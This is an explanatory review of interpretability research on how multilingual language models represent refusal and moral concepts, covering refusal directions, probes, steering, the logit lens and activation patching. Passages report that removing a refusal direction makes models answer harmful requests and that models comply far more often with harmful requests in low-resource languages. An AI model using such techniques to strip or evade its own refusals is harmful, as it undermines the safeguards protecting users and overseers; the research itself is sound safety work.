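# Shared and language-specific representations of refusal and moral concepts in multilingual language models

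## How a model can represent refusal or a moral concept, and what it would mean to share it across languages

A multilingual language model uses one set of learned numbers, its parameters, to answer questions in many languages. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. This training relies heavily on English and works better in some languages than in others. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 572 harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. The model complied with 0.4 percent of them in English and 56.6 percent in Yoruba.

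Models' moral judgments also shift with language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she first takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents when given the story in English but sided with them when given a Chinese translation. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also found substantial differences between languages when 13 models judged in six languages whether acts were permissible.

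Several different internal arrangements could produce this behavior. The model might have one representation of "harmful request" that all languages share, but that some activate less reliably. It might have a representation built around English and map other languages onto it by something like translation. Or it might have learned harmfulness separately in each language, and learned it poorly in some. A fix made in English could also work in Yoruba under the first two arrangements, but probably not under the third.

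Researchers study these representations by reading the numbers inside a model while it runs, so they need a model whose parameters they can download. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, most with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The leading commercial systems of 2026 are far larger, and it is still unclear how well the findings apply to them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

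A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in these models is typically a few thousand entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of a few dozen layers. Each layer does two things at each token. An attention step brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and a small neural network (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) transforms the vector where it stands. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

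$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$. Every layer reads from this running vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Its values at a given layer and token are the activations there. Because layers add to the vector rather than overwrite it, later layers can still use information from earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

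Each token in a prompt can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the vectors near the end can draw on the whole request. In a chat model, the software adds a few fixed markers after the user's words to close the user's turn and open the model's reply. In most work on refusal, researchers read the residual stream at one of these markers, just before the answer begins. The markers are the same whether the request is in German or Thai, which makes them convenient for comparing languages.

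### A concept as a direction

A direction is a fixed line in the space of activations along which a concept varies. For harmfulness, further one way means more harmful and further the other way means less. The idea predates chat models. In word vectors from 2013, the step from "man" to "woman" was about the same as the step from "king" to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects reasons for caution about treating this as a general law. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75 percent of such analogies in an early test but under 30 percent in a larger one. Language models also represent some concepts in other shapes, arranging the days of the week, for example, in something like a circle. Researchers therefore need to test whether wrongness is a direction for Hindi text at a given layer of a given model.

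The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. Take a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $N$ of harmless ones, record the activation $h(x)$ for each prompt $x$ at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

For a moral concept the two sets might be acts that people judge wrong and acts that they judge permissible.

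Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. Two harmful prompts have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), which average to (5, 6). Two harmless prompts have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). The difference in means is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 in the same direction. If a new prompt has the activation (5, 4), its dot product with $v$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. On the same scale, the harmful prompts average 7.8 and the harmless ones 2.8. The new prompt is above the midpoint of 5.3, so it is on the harmful side. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) calls this dot product the harmfulness score.

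The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction computed from a finite set of contrasting prompts can pick up other factors that occur alongside the target. If the harmful prompts are mostly terse commands and the harmless ones are chatty questions, the vector points partly from chatty to terse. Multilingual work has an additional risk because its prompts are often machine translations (Wang and colleagues used Google Translate and checked the results by translating them back). If the software translates dangerous words less precisely than ordinary ones, the averages would shift for reasons unrelated to the model.

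### Probes, AUC, cosine similarity and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. The score above, with a cut-off at 5.3, is about the simplest kind; many studies fit the weights by logistic regression instead. A probe may fail just because the experimenter tested for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model that had learned to play the board game Othello. Probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent. A probe for "permissible" in some language could fail for the same reason.

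AUC measures how well a score separates two classes, without requiring a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the worked example, the harmful prompts score 6.4 and 9.2 and the harmless ones 3.0 and 2.6. The harmful prompt scores higher in all four pairs, so the AUC is 1. If the harmless prompt that scored 3.0 had scored 7.0 instead, the harmful prompt would score higher in only three of the four pairs, and the AUC would be 0.75.

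AUC is convenient because it needs no cut-off, but this can make it misleading across languages. If harmful prompts in another language score 4.9 and 5.1 and harmless ones score 1.5 and 2.0, the AUC is still 1, even though every harmful prompt falls below the English cut-off of 5.3.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If another language gave a difference in means of (4, 3), its cosine similarity with the (3, 4) above would be 24/25, or 0.96. Two random vectors with 4,000 entries typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.5 is a large overlap between vectors of that size, though it would be unremarkable in two dimensions. Cosine similarity also ignores length. A language whose difference in means was (0.3, 0.4) would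 have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with English, even though its means for harmful and harmless prompts were ten times closer together.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. To add a direction, researchers compute

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding $v$ with a strength of 5 to the new prompt's (5, 4) gives (8, 8) and lifts its score from 6.2 to 11.2. To remove a direction, they subtract from each activation whatever part of it lies along that direction and leave the rest alone, so that every prompt then scores zero. The common practice is to add at one layer but to remove at all of them, since a later layer can write back what an earlier removal took out.

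### The single refusal direction, and what came after it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) combined these tools to study refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They tested 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in English. In each model, they computed differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, and found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Most multilingual work on refusal starts from this method.

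Later work in English also found that refusal can be turned on and off through a model's activations, but not only along a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent instead of averaging activations to search for vectors that control refusal. Adding such a vector should make the model refuse, and removing it should make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The search found cones of these vectors, with up to five dimensions, in which any combination of the basis vectors with non-negative weights also controls refusal.

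In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Removing a direction had less uniform effects. After the direction for safety refusals was removed, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that called for refusal on other grounds.

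These English figures are a useful baseline for comparing languages. If two kinds of refusal within English overlap by only 0.5, an overlap of 0.5 between English and Thai is weak evidence that the two languages have separate mechanisms. The English figures are slightly inflated, because most of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes them somewhat similar by construction.

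### Readable, parallel, used

Papers on shared representations often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that researchers can read a concept out of the activations, that the concept's directions in two languages are parallel, and that the model uses the direction to produce its answer. Lee and colleagues' main distinction is between forming a representation and using one. A probe tests only whether the model forms one. It can show that a model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones in Swahili, but not that any later layer uses the separation.

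Whether two directions are parallel also doesn't determine what a model will do. The (0.3, 0.4) example shows one reason, and Wang and colleagues concluded from comparing languages that matching directions are not enough to ensure refusal in all of them. Conversely, Joad and colleagues found directions that were far from parallel but had almost the same effect. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that even perpendicular directions can interfere with each other, because removing one at an early layer may change how much of the other appears in later layers.

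Only an intervention can show whether a model uses a direction, but its results must be interpreted carefully too. Steering strongly enough along the direction may force a refusal through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. This is presumably why Joad and colleagues present their steering as a test of relevance and not as proof that refusal normally depends on the direction. Removing the direction is a better test because it shows whether the model's ordinary refusals survive without it, but removal can also damage other behavior. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed the difference-in-means direction from Gemma-2-9B, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

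Fully establishing that English and Thai share a representation of refusal would require three results: a probe trained on English also classifies Thai prompts correctly, the refusal directions in the two languages are close by a reasonable measure, and removing the English direction stops the model from refusing in Thai. Few studies test all three on the same models and languages.

### Harmfulness and refusal under one name

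Papers use the terms "harmfulness direction" and "refusal direction" inconsistently, so two papers can seem to disagree when they do not. The harmfulness direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, while adding or removing the refusal direction changes whether the model refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues use both names for the same difference in means. Wang and colleagues compute a vector from translated harmful and harmless prompts and call it a refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues compute theirs in the same way, on an extension of the same dataset, but call it a harmfulness direction.

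A well-behaved model refuses nearly every harmful prompt in the sample and answers nearly every harmless one, so a direction computed from the difference in means could represent either "this is harmful" or "I am about to refuse". Separating the two requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used such cases in English and found distinct directions at different tokens.

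In a language where a model often complies with harmful requests, the choice of prompts partly determines whether the direction measures harmfulness or refusal. Wang and colleagues, for example, dropped harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse before they computed their averages, which ties their vector more closely to refusal. Moral concepts raise the same difficulty in principle, because a direction that separates cruel acts from kind ones may not be the one that changes the model's verdict from "permissible" to "wrong".

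### Three hypotheses about languages

A language's resource level is the amount of text available for training in that language. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Aziz and colleagues estimate resource level from a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They count languages above 1 percent as high-resource (including English, German, Chinese and Japanese), those between 0.1 and 1 percent as medium-resource (Arabic, Hindi, Thai), and those below 0.1 percent as low-resource (Swahili, Burmese, Yoruba).

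Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned for a given model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in that language. The label depends on both the model and the language, and the language's resource level does not determine it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, complied with 25 percent of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, but with 10 percent in Thai.

Researchers consider three hypotheses about how a model relates its languages. The first is that the model works through English, converting a Thai request into something close to an English representation and processing that. The second is that it represents meaning in a language-neutral space, where equivalent Thai and English requests share a representation and neither language has priority. The third is that each language has its own representation, which training must build from scratch. Wang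 and colleagues test versions of the first two for refusal, which they call the English-centric and the universal hypothesis.

| | Meaning passes through English | Language-neutral space | Separate representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words decoded from the middle layers | Mostly English, whatever the prompt | No language consistently favoured | The language of the prompt |
| Directions compared between languages | Each closest to the English one | All about equally close | Little overlap |
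| A direction moved to another language | Works best when it comes from English | Works from any language the model knows well | Works only at home |
| Likely cause of a failure in Yoruba | The conversion to English loses the harm | Yoruba text maps poorly into the shared space | The model never learned the concept in Yoruba |

Separate representations are the easiest of these to refute, since a single clean transfer between languages counts against them. The other two are much harder to tell apart. The most common experiment tests whether a direction computed from English prompts works in Thai, and both predict that it will. Even a Thai direction that works in English leaves some doubt, because if the model has already turned the Thai prompts into something English by the middle layers, a direction computed there is the English direction. Telling the two apart takes finer evidence, such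 as whether English directions transfer consistently better than others, or what happens when an experimenter changes the language of an activation but not its meaning.

The degree of sharing may also vary by layer and by concept. The first layers must process each language's own tokens and the last must produce its words, so any sharing should be greatest in the middle layers. Directions also tend to be clearest there. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six concepts, including refusal, in which probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Sharing can differ between concepts too, and a model might use one direction for harmful requests across languages but represent loyalty or purity separately in each language.

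Languages might differ for a related reason. Lee and colleagues report that the relation between a country and its capital takes a simple linear form in the models examined, while the relation between a company and its chief executive does not, and that this difference tracks how often the paired names occur together in the training text. Nobody has shown that the same pattern holds across languages. If it does, a single model could have a clean direction for a moral concept in German but none in Yoruba.

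## Decoding the middle layers: do multilingual models pass through English?

If a model works through English, English words should appear in its middle layers when it answers a Chinese prompt in Chinese. The usual tool for finding them is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It turns the activations of a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last. Researchers call the language of those words the model's latent language. English words do appear in many of the models they have examined, even when the prompt contains no English, but it is much less clear that this means the models work through English.

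### How the logit lens works

A model's vocabulary $V$ is the fixed list of tokens that it can produce. For each token $t$ the model stores an output vector $u_t$, which is as long as the activations themselves. After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation, takes its dot product with every output vector, and converts these scores (the logits) into probabilities. The logit lens does the same thing early, using the activation $h^{(l)}$ from layer $l$:

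$$P^{(l)}(t) = \frac{\exp\left(u_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\right)}{\sum_{s \in V} \exp\left(u_s \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\right)}$$

Here norm is the rescaling step. The exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. An experimenter runs the model, saves the activation at the last token after each layer, applies the formula to each one, and reads off the most probable tokens. The method needs no training and can be applied to any layer because all the layers share one residual stream, but a middle layer's vector may not decode to anything sensible.

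### English words in the middle of Llama-2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up 89.7 percent of the training text. Chinese made up only 0.13 percent, which was still 2.6 billion tokens.

Many tokens can't be assigned to one language ("an" is a word in English, French and German), so the researchers wrote prompts with one obvious next word. In the translation task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as *fleur*. In the repetition task it copied a Chinese word, and in the cloze task it supplied the word missing from a short description. The researchers used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could compare the probability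 of 花 with that of "flower" at every layer. They ran the same tasks in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that began with the same token as their English translation.

In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it late, and climbed steeply in the last five layers. This happened in all three model sizes. In the largest, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese after that. German, French and Russian words also appeared after their English counterparts. Mistral-7B, an open model from outside the Llama family, gave similar results for Chinese.

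The exception was the Chinese repetition task, where Chinese rose alongside English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization may explain this. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian words, and the model may pass through English less when its vocabulary has a token for the whole word. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet in the copying task Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers.

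The researchers avoided the tuned lens, a newer version of the method that learns a correction for each layer so that the layer's decoded output resembles the model's final prediction. A lens trained to predict the final Chinese word would learn to translate any English in the middle layers into Chinese, hiding the English the researchers were looking for.

They also stopped short of concluding that Llama-2 translates its input into English, partly because of a measure they call token energy, which captures how far an activation points towards output words of any kind. On a scale where a typical output vector scores 100 percent, activations in the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 20 percent until layer 70, then rose to 30 percent as Chinese became the dominant decoded language. Much of the content of the middle layers therefore lies in directions that the lens cannot decode. The researchers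 propose that these layers represent concepts, and that each concept lies near all the words that express it but nearest to the English one, because the model was trained on so much English. On this account, the model never has to produce an English sentence internally.

The English phase persists beyond early training. *OpenSeal* (2026), which describes building an open model for Southeast Asian languages, repeated the Chinese cloze test on two 7-billion-parameter models at successive points in their training. In both, English dominated around layer 24 throughout, and deeper layers moved towards Chinese. English probabilities were generally lower in the model with broader multilingual training than in the one trained only on parallel texts (the same text in two languages).

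### Which words pass through English

Words picked for a test may not behave like words in ordinary text. For *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, each write 720 sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For every word, the researchers checked whether an English equivalent appeared among the words decoded from the layers. GPT-4o graded the matches from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a word as passing through English if it had a match of at least 4, meaning a close synonym or better.

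Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did, at least in Aya and Llama. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns, but no English equivalent before *du* or *le*. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote *kweken* ("grow"), which suggests that it may sometimes select content in advance.

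In Mandarin, 71 percent of Gemma's words passed through English, compared with 69 percent of Mixtral's, 55 percent of Llama's and 41 percent of Aya's. These figures are probably too high, because each word was compared with many decoded words and so had many chances to match. Dutch and French also share some spellings with English, and no lens can distinguish Dutch *water* from English "water".

Schut and colleagues suggest that the models differ because those trained on more languages rely less on English, as do larger models. Whether the results fit the explanation based on size depends on how one counts parameters, because Mixtral-8x22B has more in total than Llama-3.1-70B but uses fewer for each token. The paper's tokenization figures give some support to the explanation based on training languages. Gemma and Aya split the Mandarin test words into almost the same number of tokens, 1.41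 and 1.47 on average, so tokenization can hardly explain why Gemma passed through English so much more often than Aya. Differences in training might explain it, although the two models differ in other ways too.

The team also tested whether topic vectors from English steer the model better than those from other languages. For each of 72 words, they computed a vector in each language, using the difference in means between sentences containing the word and contrasting sentences. While the model wrote in, say, Dutch, they added this vector and a second one that pushed the output towards Dutch. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and did not collapse into stuttering. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in.

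Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose these words in a space centred on English. They argue that in a neutral space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. This holds only if the vectors are equally good estimates of the concept. The dataset has only ten sentences per word in each language, and a model trained on far more English may represent English sentences more consistently. An English vector would then contain less noise and steer better even in a neutral space. The topic vectors from different languages also had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which is high compared with the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found between different kinds of refusal within English.

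Another of their experiments fits the idea of a language-neutral space rather well. They blended the activations for "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation in varying proportions. If each activation is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, a blend should keep the answer and change only the language. This largely happened, and accuracy for a blend was generally between the accuracies for the two languages, although the models leaned towards answering in English.

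The lens also showed explicit sexual words in Llama's middle layers while the model wrote harmless sentences, including one about shopping with friends. The rate was 18.4 percent in Dutch and 6.3 percent in English. Schut and colleagues suggest that the rate may be higher in Dutch because Meta's safety training for this model covered eight languages, including English, German and French but not Dutch. This explanation is less convincing because Mandarin was not among the eight either, yet its rate was 7.2 percent, below the 11.3 percent for French.

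### Models trained on other languages

Because Llama-2's training data was mostly English, results from it cannot show whether English has a special role or is just the most common language in a model's training data. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2 with two models built for Japanese, using the 13-billion-parameter version of each. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90 percent of them Japanese, and LLM-jp is a model trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. Many Japanese words take several tokens, so Zhong and colleagues extended the lens to sequences of tokens by multiplying the first token's probability at a given layer by the second token's probability at that layer given the first, and so on.

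When the answer was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to English, Swallow's to a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's mainly to Japanese. In the Japanese repetition and cloze tasks, English was almost absent from LLM-jp's middle layers. These layers favoured English when the model had to answer in French, and Japanese when it had to answer in Chinese. The Chinese result is a little less secure than the French one because Chinese and Japanese words for the same thing often share a character. The researchers excluded identical pairs, but their own example (原則 and 原则, "principle") differs only in the second character, so some of the probability that the lens assigned to Japanese may have come from the shared first character.

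In the examples so far, the decoded words have meant the same thing as the final answer, but Zhong and colleagues found an exception. They asked the models, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year begins. Llama-2 gave the correct answer, April, but its middle layers first favoured September, when American schools usually start. In Swallow the wrong month appeared at only one layer, and LLM-jp did not show the problem. Closeness to English words cannot by itself explain this result, because a neutral representation of "April" would decode to the English word for April. Still, this is a single question, and the association between schools and September may be so strong that Llama-2 needs several more layers to take account of "Japan".

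Aya-23 can be used to test the effect of broader training. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) applied the lens to the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Llama-2 adapted for Chinese, on 54 translation tasks involving 13 languages. When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, the words decoded between layers 20 and 27 were in several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. The words decoded from Llama-3.1 were mostly English until the last layers, and those from the Chinese-adapted model were mostly Chinese. Across all the tasks, the output language affected the decoded words more than the input language did.

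English was still the strongest language in Aya's middle layers, and Trinley and colleagues consider their hypothesis of multilingual processing only partly confirmed. Their English-to-Chinese example is also a poor test of whether Aya passes through English, because English words are expected when the input is English.

The evidence from Alibaba's Qwen models is mixed. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, briefly report finding no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, whose training data included large shares of both English and Chinese. They did find English in Mistral-7B when it classified product reviews in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that the newer Qwen-3 turned towards English at an earlier layer than a Swallow model and CAT-Thinking did. However, the questions were in English, and the study compared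 only English with everything else because it could not separate Japanese tokens from Chinese ones.

This evidence suggests that the latent language mostly follows the training data, so not every multilingual model has to pass through English. It doesn't show that LLM-jp processes text internally in Japanese, because heavy training on Japanese could produce the same result by leaving the model's concepts closer to Japanese words.

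### Reasoning in a chosen language

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an experimenter can choose the language of that reasoning. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B questions in English and started its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", translated into one of 14 other languages. The model continued in that language, and a second prompt switched it back to English for the final answer. For each layer, Xu and Zhang averaged the activations over all reasoning tokens and questions.

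The averages for different languages stayed apart, even in the middle layers. Those for Chinese, French, Spanish and German were fairly close to the English average, and those for Hebrew, Bulgarian and Tagalog were further away. The language the model reasoned in also affected its answers. The researchers sampled 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and counted how many differed in substance. The share of distinct answers was 28.6 percent when the model reasoned in English, 36 percent on average for the other languages, and 41.3 percent for Hebrew. Reasoning in languages further from English tended to produce more varied answers.

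This result is hard to reconcile with a model that turns everything into English partway through, since reasoning in Hebrew should then lead to much the same answers as reasoning in English. It is easier to reconcile with shared concepts, because an average over tokens preserves whatever marks the text as Hebrew, so the averages would differ even if each concept had a single representation for all languages. The greater variety could also mean that the model's predictions are less certain in languages it handles less well. However, another model's ratings of answer quality hardly fell, from 96.8 to an average of 95.8 out of 100.

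*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) tested commercial GPT and Gemini models on factual questions in their original language and in English translation. The models did better on the originals in every language tested. The paper concludes that models rely on the input language for internal processing as well as for output, and calls them "locally monolingual". Test scores alone can't support that conclusion, because a translation may lose a name or a nuance, and a fact may be easier to retrieve in the language in which people usually write about it. But the result does count against the simple view that these models perform best when everything is in English.

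### When the nearest word is English

The lens can show a middle layer's contents only as words from the model's vocabulary, so even a concept that belonged to no language would appear as a word in some language. That word would likely be English, because English words are frequent in training and usually take few tokens. A word that takes several tokens can never appear whole in a single reading. In Llama-3.1-70B, Schut and colleagues' test words averaged 1.39 tokens in English and 2.12 in German.

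A small example, adapted from a sketch by Wendler and colleagues, shows how a neutral concept could produce the whole pattern. The numbers are invented, and the rescaling step is left out. Suppose an activation has three entries. The first is for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), the second is for the concept of a flower, and the third is for context that no output word uses. The output vector for "flower" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and for 花 it is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have length 1, but the English vector has the larger concept entry.

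A middle layer produces the activation (0, 5, 12), whose language entry is zero. The score for "flower" is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and the score for 花 is 0.6 × 5 = 3. If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, the lens would give English a probability of 73 percent. A later layer adds 5 to the language entry, which changes the scores to 1 and 7 and raises the probability of Chinese above 99 percent. An observer would see an English phase followed by a Chinese phase, although the language entry never indicated English. The third entry, 12, makes up most of the activation but has no effect on either reading.

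An experiment on sound supports this interpretation. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) decoded the middle layers of a model that listened to 948 audio clips with English prompts. Of the top-ranked words, 52.6 percent were English and 38.5 percent were Chinese, and one concept often appeared in several languages at once. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first on 30 percent of the music clips but on only 6 percent of the others, so the Chinese words were not just common tokens that appear everywhere. The paper suggests that the model holds a language-neutral concept, which the lens shows as whichever token lies nearest, rather than thinking partly in Chinese when prompted in English.

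Other work has tried to improve the measurement. *LinguaMap* (2026) decodes a whole sequence of tokens at each layer and identifies the language from complete words, because languages share many word fragments. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares several ways of estimating the latent language on open-ended text. For a given model and method, its curves change little between subject areas or sets of languages, but they can differ substantially between models, so a result for Llama-2 is weak evidence about a newer model.

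*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracks alphabets and common function words, so it does not depend on picking one correct answer. In its English-to-Norwegian condition, the share of probability on the Latin alphabet stayed near 50 percent until layer 15 and reached 94 percent by layer 19. The share on English function words peaked at 47 percent at layer 22 and then fell to 3 percent. With Russian as the target, the share on Cyrillic did not rise sharply until layer 24. The paper interprets this as a default to English and other well-represented Latin-script languages, which the model later overrides. This seems to conflict with Schut and colleagues' finding that function words rarely pass through English, but the two measures differ. A layer can favour English function words in general without showing the English equivalent of the particular word the model goes on to write.

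Better lenses will probably not settle the question, because a model that works in English and a model whose concepts lie nearest to English words can produce the same readings. But only the first should make mistakes caused by ambiguous English words. German, for example, has separate words for the bat that flies (*Fledermaus*) and the bat that hits a ball (*Schläger*). A model that reduced both to the English word "bat" should sometimes confuse them when translating from German to Chinese.

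Another test would remove whatever marks an activation as English and leave the rest unchanged. This should damage a model's answers in Chinese if the model works in English, but do little harm if English is only the nearest label for its activations. Zhong and colleagues came close to showing that such a separation is possible. In Swallow, they averaged the change in activations between layer 26 and layer 40 over 30 pairs of English and Japanese words. Adding this average vector to an activation from layer 26 switched the top decoded words from English to Japanese while keeping their meaning, and a few of the vector's entries accounted for most of the change. But they only decoded the altered activation with the lens and did not test whether the later layers could use it.

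The uncertainty is greater for refusal and moral concepts, because most of these experiments used words like "flower", "music" and "lake". Researchers have found English safety words in the middle layers of at least one multilingual model, Sarvam-30B, but the same doubt applies to this finding. The doubt may matter even more for moral terms that lack an English equivalent. The Japanese word *giri* names a kind of social obligation, and the lens might decode a distinctly Japanese representation of it as "duty" because English has no closer word, making a language-specific concept look like an English one. In patching experiments, researchers copy activations from one prompt into another and observe the effect on the model. These experiments can test whether languages share a representation without relying on the nearest word.

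## Interventions and feature tracing: are concepts shared beneath the words?

Researchers who use patching and similar interventions have mostly found that models use the same concepts across languages in their middle layers, at least for everyday nouns, adjectives and grammatical categories. They have had more difficulty showing whether these shared concepts are neutral between languages or biased towards English.

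### Copying a concept from one prompt into another

In activation patching, the experimenter saves an activation from a model's run on one prompt (the source) and writes it over an activation at the same layer in the same model's run on another prompt (the target). The later layers then compute with the copied vector. If the answer changes, the vector must have carried information that those layers use.

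Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. In their main example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt starts with five example translations. The researchers copied the activation at the last token before the answer from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. They averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts with different words.

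| Layer of the copy | Typical answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Target | Target |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) | Target | Source |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) | Source | Source |

Copying the vector makes no difference up to layer 11, so the vector contains nothing specific to either translation yet. Between layers 12 and 16, it contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not the concept of a book. The model apparently determines the language of its answer before the concept, so an experimenter can change one without the other. The middle phase was weaker in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, where the two steps seem to overlap more.

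To get "book" in Chinese, the researchers had to copy activations from a different position, the last token of the German word *Buch*. They wrote these over the activations at the French word *citron*, from a chosen layer onwards. The model then answered with the Chinese word for "book" if the copying began no later than layer 15. After that layer, the information needed from *citron* had already reached the last token of the prompt. So activations from a German word, in a prompt that called for Italian, could serve as the input to a translation from French into Chinese.

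### Averaging a concept over five languages

There are two ways to explain this. The model might represent the concept of a book separately from any language, or it might represent a specifically German concept and have its own route for translating German into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging, much as Schut and colleagues later blended English and Dutch activations. Suppose that the activation for concept $c$ in language $l$ is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, $z_{c,l} = z_c + z_l$. The average over $k$ languages is then

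$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l} z_{c,l} = z_c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l} z_l$$

Averaging the representations across languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language. If the two were inseparable, the average would mix the German, Russian and Spanish representations of "book", and the translation should get worse.

The researchers averaged the activations from five source prompts, with inputs in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and answers in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Patching in this average made the correct Chinese word more probable than patching from a single German prompt did. Averaging over five sets of examples for the same language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement must have come from mixing languages. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B.

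One of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the answer, so the Chinese word itself may account for part of the gain. Another of the team's experiments is less open to this objection because the answers were in English and none of the source languages was. The team patched averaged activations into prompts for English dictionary definitions. Llama-2's definitions matched the reference definitions about as closely as when the prompt contained the word itself, or more closely.

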